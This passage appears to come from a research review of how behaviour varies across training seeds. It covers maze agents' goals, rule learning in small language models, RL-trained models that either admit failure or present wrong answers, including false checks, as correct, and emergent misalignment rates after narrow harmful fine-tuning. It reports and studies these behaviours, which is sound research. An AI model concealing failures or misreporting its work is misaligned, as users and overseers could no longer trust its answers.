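Mini and colleagues also changed which way the mouse went by editing the network's internal activity. About halfway through the network, this activity forms 128 grids of numbers, called channels. In 11 of them, high values mark the position of the cheese.

The researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. The most probable move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40% when the cheese was in a different place. Randomness in choosing moves can't explain the difference, because the comparison uses the most probable move.

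In their examples, the effect depended on where the cheese had been in the other maze. The mouse went to that position if it was near the top-right corner, but ignored it and went to the corner if it was far away. The regression showed the same dependence, but here the walls and the real cheese stayed where they were, so the regression result is unlikely to merely reflect some other feature of mazes where the cheese is far from the corner.

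The 11 channels don't fully control the choice. Even when their values were taken from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the most probable move stayed the same in 60% of cases. Moving the real cheese also attracted the mouse more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

Another edit used the difference between the network's activity with the cheese present and with it absent. Subtracting this difference in 100 mazes made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding it had no effect, perhaps because subtracting it mostly hides the cheese from the network, while adding it only signals cheese that the network already detects. A similar edit made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, and using both edits combined their effects. The network's tendencies to pursue the cheese and the corner can therefore be adjusted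 at least partly independently.

### Consistent choices among 24 objects

An agent that pursues different goals in different episodes may still have consistent preferences. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score, where the difference between two objects' scores is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. For example, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, A's score is 1 above B's. If it also chooses B over C 73% of the time, A's score is 2 above C's, so the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. If it usually chose C over A instead, no set of scores would fit all three choices.

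Each agent's scores for the 24 objects correctly predicted which object it favoured in 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, excluding near-ties, where the two objects' shares differed by less than ten percentage points. If an agent's preference in one pair were unrelated to its preferences in the others, about half the predictions would be correct.

This accuracy shows that the agents ranked the objects fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that their preferences were graded, because an agent that always chose the higher-ranked object would be just as predictable. The evidence for graded preferences is how often the agents chose each object. Among episodes that reached either object, a guess of 50% for every pair was off by an average of 21 percentage points, so the agents chose the more popular object in a pair about 71% of the time on average. If they had always made the same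 choice within a pair, the guess would have been off by 50 points.

The fitted scores predicted the held-out shares to within about nine points on average. Sampling error alone would produce a difference of about four points for an evenly matched pair with 100 usable episodes, so the scores capture much of the pattern but probably not all of it. Some of the even splits may also have little to do with preference. Brown and Young report that agents typically didn't pursue most objects, and an agent that pursues neither object in a pair may still run into one by accident.

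One reason an agent can have several goals is its training history. When Brown and Young trained an agent on a blue diamond and then on a cross, it still pursued blue objects and diamonds as well as crosses. Agents they trained on more colours and shapes later pursued more objects.

However, an agent could show graded preferences without choosing by chance. Each share is an average over many mazes, so the shares would be just as graded if the agent always went to the object with the highest score after a penalty for distance. Brown and Young's scores describe p for each pair of objects, and running the same mazes again would show how much q(x) varies around p.

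The scores also can't show how much the training seed affects an agent's preferences, because Brown and Young used only one seed for each training history. Their average prediction error, measured in a unit of information, was 0.151 when they predicted preferences from history and 0.092 when they fitted scores to each agent. About half of this gap appears when they require an object's score to be the sum of a colour score and a shape score. Training agents on 60 histories, with five seeds for each, would show how much the seed contributes to the gap and would take about as many agents as the original experiment.

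### Agents and levels together

A model that covers several agents and several mazes can separate all these sources of variation. Call each particular maze a level. The log-odds that agent i pursues the intended goal in level j are

log-odds = μ₀ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ,

where μ₀ is a constant that sets the overall average. The agent effect aᵢ is high for agents that tend to pursue the intended goal everywhere. The level effect bⱼ is high for mazes where most agents pursue it, such as those with the cheese close to the corner. The agent-by-level effect cᵢⱼ describes how a particular agent departs from that pattern in a particular maze. Converting the log-odds to a probability gives the agent's chance of pursuing the intended goal on each run through that maze, and any remaining variation between runs is chance.

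The table shows how often two agents pursue the intended goal in two levels. The overall average is 50% in every row.

| What decides the goal | Agent A, level 1 | Agent A, level 2 | Agent B, level 1 | Agent B, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The agent | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The level | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The combination of agent and level | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

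In the last row, each agent and each level averages 50%, as if every choice were a coin toss, but knowing both the agent and the level is enough to predict every choice. The colour channels that Ramanauskas and Şimşek identified could produce this pattern, since an agent that uses only the green channel should go for green lines but not red ones, and an agent that uses only the red channel should do the reverse.

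To measure the four sources, a tester runs every agent at least twice through each of the same levels and compares pairs of results. With an average of 60%, two results from different agents in different levels agree 52% of the time. Suppose the other comparisons give these figures:

| Two results from | Agreement | Half the excess over 52% |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent in different levels | 60% | 0.04 |
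| Different agents in the same level | 62% | 0.05 |
| The same agent in the same level | 88% | 0.18 |

If the intended goal counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the covariance of the two results is half the excess. Agents therefore contribute 0.04 to the total variance of 0.24, and levels contribute 0.05. Two episodes with the same agent in the same level share both of these effects and the agent-by-level effect, which must contribute the other 0.09 of their covariance. The remaining 0.06 of the variance is chance.

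In this example, differences between agents make up a sixth of the variance, as in the graded population used earlier. Someone who saw only each agent's total might attribute the other five sixths to chance, but chance accounts for only a quarter. This calculation uses variances of the results, whereas mixed-effects logistic regression can estimate the spread of aᵢ, bⱼ and cᵢⱼ in log-odds and can include features such as the distance to the cheese.

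Mini and colleagues' main experiment can't separate bⱼ from cᵢⱼ, because it tested only one network, with no others to compare in the same maze. But they also repeated their regression on networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in smaller or larger regions at the top right. They compared 13 networks, including the main one, in about 550 mazes each. All 13 were less likely to reach the cheese when it was farther from the corner or more steps away. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one.

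The first two distances therefore seem to have a level effect that these networks share. Differences between networks in the size of the effects are harder to interpret. For the main network, the weight on steps was −0.35 in the smaller sample and −0.58 in the full one, so some of this variation is probably sampling error. Each network also had a different training region, which could have changed its response to distance even if the seed made no difference.

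Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 100 agents are better suited to the model, because they differed only in seed and all ran through the same 1,000 mazes. Their existing results could be used to separate agent effects from level effects, but because each agent ran each maze only once, the agent-by-level effect can't be separated from chance. If the agents sampled their moves, a second run through the same mazes would make that possible. It would require 100,000 short episodes for each pair of objects and no further training.

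## Language models that learn one rule or another depending on the seed

Researchers have also retrained small language models with dozens or hundreds of seeds and looked at how the results are distributed. These models follow one rule or another, or have a skill or lack it, but they don't pursue goals. The grammar experiments are the closer parallel to goals because two rules fit the training data equally well, just as reaching the cheese and reaching the corner did.

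Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained models to turn statements into questions, so that "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" A model can do this by moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence (the linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English). Both rules moved the same word in every training question. They move different words in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't". A model's score is the share of such sentences where it follows the hierarchical rule, so the score corresponds to p.

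All the models were perfect on new sentences where the rules agree. Where the rules disagree, their behaviour depended first on the training data. The training set also included statements to copy, some with a clause in the middle, which favours the hierarchical rule. When no statements had a clause in the middle, none of the 50 seeds learned that rule. With a mixture of sentence types, the outcome varied from seed to seed.

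Zhao and colleagues repeated the task with 80 seeds per setting. When 10% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, some models scored 0% and others 80% to 100%. At 90%, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some still scored 0%. Three-layer models trained on the same data formed a single group around 70% instead of two opposed groups, and few reached 100%. Zhao and colleagues think these smaller networks lacked the capacity to learn either rule fully.

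The proportions don't carry over to maze agents, because these models learned by predicting the next word, without rewards, and produced one sentence per test instead of a series of moves. But changing the seed did sort the language models into separate groups when the training data permitted two solutions, a possibility the maze experiments left open.

### Skills that only some seeds acquire

Zhao and colleagues also trained small models to count from one number to another and to add long numbers, then tested them on longer problems. Counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers were tested on sequences of 60, and addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40 digits. They used 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition at each network size. An answer counted as correct only if all of it was right. Each addition model answered 64,000 problems, so sampling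 error in its score is negligible.

At many model sizes, the scores formed a low cluster and a high one. The smallest addition models all failed. The high cluster appeared abruptly once the network had three layers, or two attention heads (the units that pick out relevant earlier text) per layer. As networks grew beyond that point, the number of runs in the high cluster and the scores within it gradually rose.

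Someone who trained one model per size would probably see a sudden breakthrough instead. The most common result switches from failure to success once successes outnumber failures, even if the share of successes has only risen from 45% to 55%. In a summary for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Zhao and colleagues conclude that a single model is a poor guide to what models of its size can do.

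The average can also mislead. Over part of the range of widths, widening the counting network lowered the mean score only because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs kept improving.

For a larger model, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Retraining these from scratch would have taken too much compute, so they reset the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer to random numbers, then continued training on different mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They trained 80 models this way on each mixture. Because these models shared most of their starting weights, retraining from scratch might produce a different spread of results.

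| Model and share of exam questions in training | Accuracy across seeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, 5% | Most near 0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion parameters, over 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 10% | All around 25% or above |

The models in the upper cluster of the second row reliably reply with one of the four letters, which scores 25% on average even if they are guessing. Some of them have also recovered some knowledge. In the terms used for maze agents, the upper and lower clusters differ in capability.

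### Does the scoring create the groups?

Pass-or-fail scoring can produce two clusters from a single kind of model. This objection comes from a debate about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden jumps arise because researchers use pass-or-fail scores to measure abilities that improve smoothly.

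For example, in long addition, if a model gets each digit right with probability a and its errors are independent, it gets a 40-digit answer entirely right with probability a⁴⁰.

| Accuracy per digit | Fully correct 40-digit answers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

Suppose the error rate per digit varies smoothly from seed to seed, and its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median rate is 1.7%, and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. About half the models then get either fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers right. A histogram of their scores peaks at both ends, even though there is only one kind of model. A low temperature can turn a graded preference into two peaks through similar mathematics.

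Zhao and colleagues replied by replacing the pass-or-fail score with a continuous one. A language model's loss on a token (here, a piece of the answer) is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Their error score takes the worst loss in each answer and averages it over the test set X:

error = (1/|X|) Σₓ maxᵢ Lᵢ(x),

where Lᵢ(x) is the loss on token i of answer x. They use the worst loss because an average over the whole answer would hide a single bad digit. A loss of 5 on one digit in 40 and almost none on the rest averages only about 0.13. The score has no threshold, since a small change in the token losses can make only a small change in the largest of them.

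The addition models still formed clusters on this measure. The evidence from counting is weaker. Even in the setting with the clearest split, the failed runs, about a quarter of the total, formed a wide bump on a long tail instead of a tight cluster.

For the smaller Qwen model at 10% exam questions, the distribution of MMLU loss across seeds also had more than one peak (Hartigan's dip test, p < 0.001). The dip test was also significant for loss on the grammar task. Because loss is continuous, these tests avoid the false positives that can occur when only a few scores are possible. Loss on ordinary training text had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so the clusters don't simply come from some runs having trained badly overall.

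The reply is convincing against the claim that thresholds alone made the groups, but it doesn't show that every continuous scale would have two peaks. Like log-odds, loss spreads out probabilities near zero, but it squeezes together those near one. Zhao and colleagues found that loss revealed clusters among low-scoring models that accuracy had lumped together. But two models that give the right answer probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand are far apart on the loss scale, even though both nearly always fail.

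Other researchers have checked the objection without many seeds. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored saved checkpoints on MMLU by the probability of the correct choice, and performance still began to rise sharply at about the same point in training. This is evidence that jumps within a run are real, but it doesn't show how results would be distributed across runs. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists two-peaked results across seeds as one of the discontinuities that remain under continuous measures.

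### Runs that change rules during training

Each run in these experiments supplied one final model. Qin and colleagues also tested their grammar models every 2,000 steps during training and found that many had not settled on a rule. These models' scores on the sentences where the rules differ swung widely, even though training loss and accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed steady.

To measure the swings, they used total variation, the average change in score from one checkpoint to the next:

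TV = (1/|T|) Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where Accₜ is the score at checkpoint t and |T| is the number of checkpoints. Training lasted 300,000 steps, which gives about 150 of them. Four imaginary runs show what the measure picks up.

| Run | Final score | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the hierarchical rule throughout | 100% | 0 |
| Switches once from the linear to the hierarchical rule | 100% | 0.007 |
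| Swings between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint | 20% or 80% | 0.6 |
| Stays at 50% | 50% | 0 |

Total variation is therefore high for runs that keep reversing, and a single complete change of rule hardly affects it. Qin and colleagues found that, across five mixtures of training sentences, all the stable runs ended at about 0% or 100%, while runs with high total variation ended in between. The final scores had two clear peaks only when the researchers left out the unstable runs.

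Training can be stable even when a model hasn't learned a general rule. When the copied statements had fewer than five different sentence structures, training was stable but the models memorized. With only one structure, they applied the hierarchical rule to familiar and similar structures but did no better than chance on very different ones, which explains their middling scores. With five to 20 structures, training became unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

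Zhao and colleagues found two peaks in the same task without excluding any runs. They trained for twice as long, 600,000 steps, so more runs may have had time to settle.

Testing a saved model many times measures only that model, so it can't detect oscillation during training. Suppose every run switches back and forth between the two rules and spends 60% of late training on the hierarchical one. If 100 runs stop at the same step, about 60 of the saved models will follow the hierarchical rule and 40 the linear one. Each will follow its rule consistently, so ρ will be close to 1 and the models will look like two fixed types. Yet no seed is tied to either rule, and stopping a few thousand steps later would put different seeds in each group.

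Comparing checkpoints far apart in the same run can show whether the model has settled on one rule or is still switching between rules, because checkpoints from a run that is still switching would often follow different rules. The grammar experiments included both kinds of run, so the final rule was lasting for some seeds and depended on when training stopped for others.

A model can also lose a rule permanently during training. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained small models on web text and tested whether a girl's name made them continue with "she". One model did so on 94% of test items at step 925 and on almost none by step 3,500, although the training text still contained examples of the rule. A stronger tendency to write "he" had displaced it. Accuracy rose and fell in the same way for two other seeds and for the smaller models in Pythia, a public collection of language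 models with saved checkpoints. Most runs shared this pattern, so testing more seeds at step 925 would not have shown that the rule was temporary.

### Later experiments with many seeds

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 79 grammar models using Qin and colleagues' procedure. The models differed essentially only in seed, and they again formed two clusters, one linear and one hierarchical. The team overlaps with those of the earlier grammar studies.

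They also trained 270 models to judge strings of brackets. A model could check that every bracket closed properly (the nesting rule) or just count the brackets to see if there were as many closing as opening ones. Both rules fit the training data perfectly. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a model scored 100% if it followed the nesting rule and 0% if it counted.

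Of the 90 one-layer models, 72 counted brackets. The other 18 accepted any string that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest, so they gave nearly identical answers to each string. They scored about 55%, close to what random guessing would give, because about 55% of the test strings began with a closing bracket. No model used this rule on ordinary strings, where it would have failed. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones.

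All 18 came from the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Those 30 included two network widths, but the seed seems to have determined whether a model learned counting or the first-bracket rule. In the full set of 270, the researchers also varied depth, width and weight decay, with 15 seeds per combination. The clusters in the full set therefore partly reflect these settings and don't show the distribution that a single combination would produce.

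Of Li and colleagues' 90 three-layer models, 20 scored below 10%, 13 scored at least 90%, and 57 fell in between. This spread fits poorly with the view, which the researchers say their results support, that there is no continuum between following one rule and following another. Only 53% of all the models settled before training ended, which the researchers defined as a score staying at or below 20% or at or above 80%. Changing either the starting weights or the order of the data could shift a score by more than 90 percentage points.

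In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, an independent team (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later studied when models learn a task, using ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia model. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models learned it at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. The models that learned it did so abruptly and at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

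Ten seeds are too few to show the shape of a distribution, but the timing suggests how two groups could arise. If every run eventually makes the same sudden jump, at a time that varies smoothly between seeds, then training can stop when some runs have the skill and others don't. The seeds would differ only in how long they take to jump, and longer training would move runs from the group without the skill to the group with it.

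Baherwani and colleagues also found evidence that the jump reflects a change inside the network. When they copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the previous checkpoint, they recovered most of the improvement. This would be hard to explain if the jump came only from the scoring method.

In smaller studies, too, results vary most when a rule is barely learnable. In *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), two of three image-style generative models learned a rule about whether counts were odd or even, while the third increasingly memorized its training data instead. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), two of 24 runs, both with little relevant training data, failed to learn to combine skills. The failed runs had low training loss and gave confident answers, so ordinary training measurements did not reveal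 the failures. Both studies used only three seeds per setting, too few to estimate how common failure is.

### A cluster and a continuum

Some populations fit neither two tight groups nor a single hump. One example is the reinforcement learning agents in Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. They move around a 5 × 5 grid as a simulated patient's symptoms worsen. Medicine gives temporary relief. Visiting certain gene sites in the right order brings lasting recovery, but the agent can't directly observe whether it has triggered the recovery.

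The researchers trained several algorithms with 50 seeds each. One was standard Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action and here had no memory of the sites it had visited. Some of its seeds clustered tightly at low rewards, and the rest spread widely across higher ones. Sixteen of the 50 triggered recovery in at most 15% of test episodes, 25 did so in more than half, and nine fell in between. The overall rate of 42% describes neither group well.

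A model with two groups, each with a single choice probability, would not account for the spread in the upper part of the distribution. A model with a narrow low group and a wide high group would fit better, but so might a single beta distribution with a peak at the low end and a long tail. Corazza and colleagues report no formal comparison of these models, and 50 seeds may not be enough to decide between them. Lasting recovery earned more reward in training too, so the agents in the low cluster had failed to learn the better strategy rather than learned a proxy goal.

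The middling seeds are also hard to interpret because the researchers smoothed each seed's results over roughly the last ten checkpoints to reduce noise. A smoothed rate of 50% could come from an agent that consistently triggers recovery in half its episodes, or from one that almost always triggers it at some checkpoints and almost never at others.

Such changes did occur with another algorithm in the same experiment, a neural network that saw the last four steps. For 39 of its 50 seeds, the share of episodes in which the agent triggered recovery fell at least once from 90% or more to 20% or less over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints. For most seeds, then, whether the saved agent triggered recovery reliably or rarely could depend on which of the last few checkpoints the researchers kept.

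## Safety-relevant behaviour in retrained language models

When a language model fails at a task, it can say so or present a wrong answer as if it were right. A reward for correct answers doesn't determine which it does, because a failed attempt gets the same reward either way. Feng and colleagues retrained small language models many times and measured how often each retrained model admitted failure. They sampled many answers from each one, so their study covers variation between and within runs.

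Admitting failure is a behaviour, not a goal. A corner-seeking mouse finds its way around walls to reach the corner, but a model that stays silent about a wrong answer may not be pursuing any goal. In both cases, though, the training reward does not determine which behaviour the agent learns.

### Twenty runs of one recipe

The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, for example making 10 from 3, 5, 18 and 19. A failed answer might report that no exact solution was found, give a wrong expression without comment, or present a false check as proof of success.

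Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 865 correct solutions and 135 honest reports of failure. They then ran reinforcement learning on this model 20 times, with a different seed and 300 steps each time, and rewarded only correct solutions. They gave every trained model the same 20 problems and sampled 24 answers to each. A run's admission rate is the share of its failed answers that admit failure, and it corresponds to p for a mouse.

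The rate of admitting failure ranged from 0.257 to 0.903 across the runs (standard deviation 0.185), while the share of answers that solved the problem ranged from 0.340 to 0.490 (standard deviation 0.047). The two rates were essentially uncorrelated, so the runs that rarely admitted failure were no worse at arithmetic.

Each run had about 280 failed answers, so the sampling error in its admission rate was only about 0.03. The variance in admission rates between runs was therefore roughly 40 times what identical models would have produced. Yet differences between runs accounted for only about 14% of the variance in single answers (ρ = 0.14). The rest was within runs, because every run admitted some failures and not others.

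The researchers had chosen the 20 problems because the starting model failed on them and admitted it, which might have exaggerated the spread. But when they tested the runs on 80 other problems, admission rates still ranged from 0.12 to 0.88. Some of the spread came from wording. The main detector looked for phrases such as "unable to find" and "closest", so it would miss admissions from a run that learned to phrase them differently. When the researchers counted every wording that any of their seven detectors recognised, the standard deviation fell from 0.185 to 0.113, which is still far more than sampling error alone would produce.

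### Other models and tasks

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second set of Qwen runs, larger Qwen models, and OLMo-2-1B, an open model from another family. They also tried a second task, which was to find the shortest path through a small grid. The last column of the table gives the spread of the admission rates in log-odds for settings where they report it.

| Setting | Runs | Solve rate | Admission rate | Standard deviation of admission rate | Fitted spread in log-odds |
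|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 0.340–0.490 | 0.257–0.903 | 0.185 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 1.5B, second set | 20 | 0.530–0.740 | 0.171–0.895 | 0.220 | 0.95 |
| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 20 | 0.375–0.492 | 0.072–0.903 | 0.255 | 1.22 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.150–0.561 | 0.000–0.770 | 0.281 | 2.28 |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0.460–0.610 | 0.000–0.986 | 0.349 | 2.81 |
| Qwen 32B, Countdown | 8 | 0.302–0.619 | 0.056–0.628 | 0.238 | – |
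| Qwen 1.5B, PPO | 8 | 0.227–0.263 | 0.673–0.814 | 0.047 | – |

Results for the larger models are harder to interpret because their skill at the task also varied more from run to run. The researchers did not train the 32B model on failure reports and instead asked for them in the prompt. Its rates depended heavily on the detector, and estimates calibrated by blind reading of the answers ranged from 0.173 to 1.000.

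The spread isn't always wide. The runs in the last row used PPO, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and differed from one another by at most 14 percentage points. They also solved fewer problems, so the algorithm may not be the reason for the narrower spread. In smaller tests, three runs of Phi-4 all admitted failure at high rates although their skill varied widely, and three runs of a distilled Qwen model ended close together. Three runs of Gemma-2-2B didn't show the broad pattern either. Samples this small could easily miss an unusual run.

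### Grouped or graded?

To remove sampling noise, Feng and colleagues fitted the logit-normal model to the number of admissions among each run's failed answers. The model treats sampling noise as coin tosses, and the width of its bell curve in log-odds describes the remaining scatter. They simulated 1,000 datasets from the fitted model to get a confidence interval for the width.

For the main runs, the width was 0.86, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.13. The mean admission rate was 62.8%, which puts the median run at about 65%. A run one standard deviation below the median would then admit about 44% of its failures, and a run one standard deviation above it would admit about 82%. The solve rates had a width of only about 0.17 on the same scale.

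Feng and colleagues don't test for groups, so the following is an inference from their summary figures. A logit-normal population can have two peaks in p only if its width exceeds √2, or about 1.41. The whole interval for the main runs is below that, so the fitted curve has one peak, at an admission rate of about 0.72. The curve for the second Qwen set also has one peak. OLMo's interval, 0.81 to 1.58, includes the threshold.

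But the model assumes a single bell curve in log-odds, so it can't show whether the runs fall into groups. The range of rates provides a separate check. If the main runs formed two groups, each with a single rate, the most extreme runs would put those rates near 0.26 and 0.90. With a mean of 0.628, the standard deviation would then be 0.32 instead of 0.185. Many runs must therefore have had intermediate rates, which favours a graded spread, although groups that vary internally remain possible.

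At 7B the width of 2.28 is well above the threshold. The mean of 0.32 implies a median run at about 0.21, which is close enough to the centre for the fitted curve to have two peaks, one almost at 0 and the other at about 0.97. The data give little support to the second peak, because the curve predicts that about 13% of runs, or two or three of the 19, would have rates above 0.77, and none did. The shape also depends on the detector. Broader detectors gave standard deviations of 0.23 to 0.26, and one of them raised the mean to 0.52. At that mean, those standard deviations correspond to a width of about 1.2 to 1.4, which gives a single broad peak.

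The evidence for two peaks is strongest in the shortest-path runs. Their fitted curve, with a width of 2.81, has two peaks unless the median run admits less than 1.5% or more than 98.5% of its failures. A median that extreme would imply a standard deviation of about 0.2, but the researchers measured 0.349. At least 48% of the variance in single answers lay between these runs, whatever their mean. But a single bell curve in log-odds produces both peaks, so they don't show that there were two kinds of run. This test also used only nine problems.

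### What a run's average leaves out

Like a mouse whose goal depends on the maze, a run with an admission rate of 0.6 might admit every failure on some problems and none on others. The fitted widths can't show whether this happens, because the model assumes that all of a run's failed answers have the same chance of being admitted. The experiment's design could show it, since all 20 runs answered the same 20 problems 24 times each, as the crossed model of agents and levels requires. However, only failures count, so a run that usually solves a problem supplies few answers for it. Runs that fail on different problems might then seem to differ in candour. Feng and colleagues checked this by reweighting every run to the same mix of failures, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates shrank only from 0.646 to 0.629.

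In other tests, small features of the text affected whether an admission followed. Most of the models reached a point where a report of failure could begin (median probability 0.952), but they differed in whether they then made one. When the researchers stopped an answer at that point and inserted the blank line that came before failure reports in training, the mean admission rate in one test rose from 0.71 to 0.83, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.156 to 0.069. Resuming at the same point without the blank line changed the spread only slightly. Part of the difference between runs therefore came from how readily they began a report.

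### What makes runs diverge

Training runs with the same seed can still produce models that behave differently. Feng and colleagues trained the same model six times with the same seed and data, changing only how the computer divided each batch of answers into smaller pieces. This division would not affect the training update in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so adding numbers in a different order changes the last digits. The six runs ended with admission rates from 0.186 to 0.848 and solve rates from 0.327 to 0.463. When the researchers repeated a run with the same division on the same type of hardware, the result was identical to the last bit in all five attempts.

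Rounding errors can have such large effects because a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers. A tiny change in probabilities eventually changes a sampled word, and from then on the model learns from different text.

Runs could also diverge in the second half of training. The researchers saved one run's complete state at step 150, halfway through training, and continued it ten times with the same order of problems but newly sampled answers. The ten continuations ended with admission rates from 0.112 to 0.880. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, four of which measured the rate of a neutral phrase instead of admissions. The median standard deviation across the eight tests was 0.10. Ten continuations from another run's halfway point ended between 0.556 and 0.911.

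The seed therefore didn't fix a run's rate at the start. The standard deviation of the rate across the 20 main runs grew from 0.061 at step 15 to 0.139 at step 150 and 0.185 at step 300, while the mean changed little. The order of the runs at step 150 barely predicted their order at step 300 (rank correlation 0.14). Each saved model has its own p, as a mouse does, but a model saved later in the same run may have a very different p. Three outcome-only runs that the researchers continued to step 600 all ended below 0.04 on the main detector, while five 7B runs still ranged from 0 to 0.918.

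To test whether admitting failure is a special case, Feng and colleagues trained models to open with "Thanks for the question." in a randomly chosen half of the examples. Nothing in the prompt indicated when to use the phrase, and the reward did not depend on it. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0 to 0.90 across 20 runs. They then added a line to each prompt reading either "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and put the phrase in every A example and no B example. The reward still did not depend on the phrase, but at step 300, 19 of the 20 runs always followed this rule and the other followed it 99.3% of the time.

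With the marker, behaviour that had looked random depended entirely on context, and nearly all the differences between runs disappeared. This is consistent with the idea that behaviour varies across runs when training doesn't determine it. Some comparisons were less clear. Results for a sentence about a copper kettle, which the models learned to add after failures, ranged from 0.59 to 0.94, while those for a line of verse in the same role ranged from 0.10 to 0.91.

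### Penalising drift from the starting model

Feng and colleagues could narrow the spread without rewarding admissions directly. They added a penalty whenever the model moved away from its starting point on answers that were wrong but correctly formatted. For each word or part of a word, let r be the logarithm of the probability under the starting model minus the logarithm under the current one. The penalty is proportional to

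eʳ − r − 1,

which is zero when the probabilities agree and positive when they differ in either direction. Halving a probability gives 0.31, and doubling it gives 0.19.

| Setting | Standard deviation of admission rate, without and with penalty | Mean admission rate, without and with penalty | Change in solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 0.189 and 0.089 | 0.63 and 0.68 | −6 points |
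| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 0.281 and 0.090 | 0.32 and 0.80 | +7 points |

On the shortest-path task, the penalty cut the standard deviation to about 30% of its former value and the solve rate by eight points.

A higher mean can shrink a standard deviation by itself, since rates have less room to vary near 1. At 7B, however, the penalty also cut the width in log-odds from 2.28 to roughly 0.55, far below the threshold for two peaks. The same model and task can therefore produce a wide spread or a single narrow peak, depending on one term in the training objective.

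Slower learning explains some of the narrowing in the 1.5B Countdown runs. Halfway through training, the runs without the penalty solved about as many problems as the penalised runs did at the end. The standard deviation of the runs without the penalty was 0.139 at that point, still wider than the penalised runs' 0.089.

The penalty also affected how far a run could diverge later. The researchers continued runs from ten halfway points reached with the penalty on. The standard deviation was 0.065 when the continuations kept the penalty and 0.138 when they dropped it. Introducing the penalty only at the halfway point reduced the standard deviation by less, and that reduction may have been due to chance.

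A penalty of this kind preserves whatever the starting model did. In the Countdown experiment, the starting model admitted 68% of its failures, so staying close to it was useful. In the shortest-path experiment, the starting model admitted failure in only 9 of 75 test answers, and the penalty did not detectably raise the average.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is an unintended effect of training a model on a narrow harmful task, which makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The resulting models are often called misaligned, but most of their answers in the original study were not. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that about 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, and about 6% of answers to a wider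 set of 48.

Such a figure is a rate within a model and gives little information about where the harmful answers fall. In a typical evaluation, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) samples 100 answers to each of eight questions, averages the misaligned share over the questions, and shows error bars across three training runs. A rate of 25% could come entirely from two of the eight questions, and checking this requires the data behind the average.

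Some of the variation in a misaligned model's behaviour depends on the question it is asked. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question and had other language models score them for harmlessness. In one comparison, average scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100 depending on the question. Their larger sets contained 320 and 1,414 questions. A statistical model that used only the language model's internal response to each question, recorded before the harmful training, could predict 20% to 50% of the variance in scores afterwards. What makes a question risky therefore partly predates the fine-tuning.

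Pooled misalignment rates also depend on the questions asked. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. The models' misalignment rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%, respectively, on 168 prompts with eight answers each, and 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7% on nine other prompts with 16 answers each. With only one model per dataset, the gap between the financial and medical models could come from the data or from chance differences between training runs.

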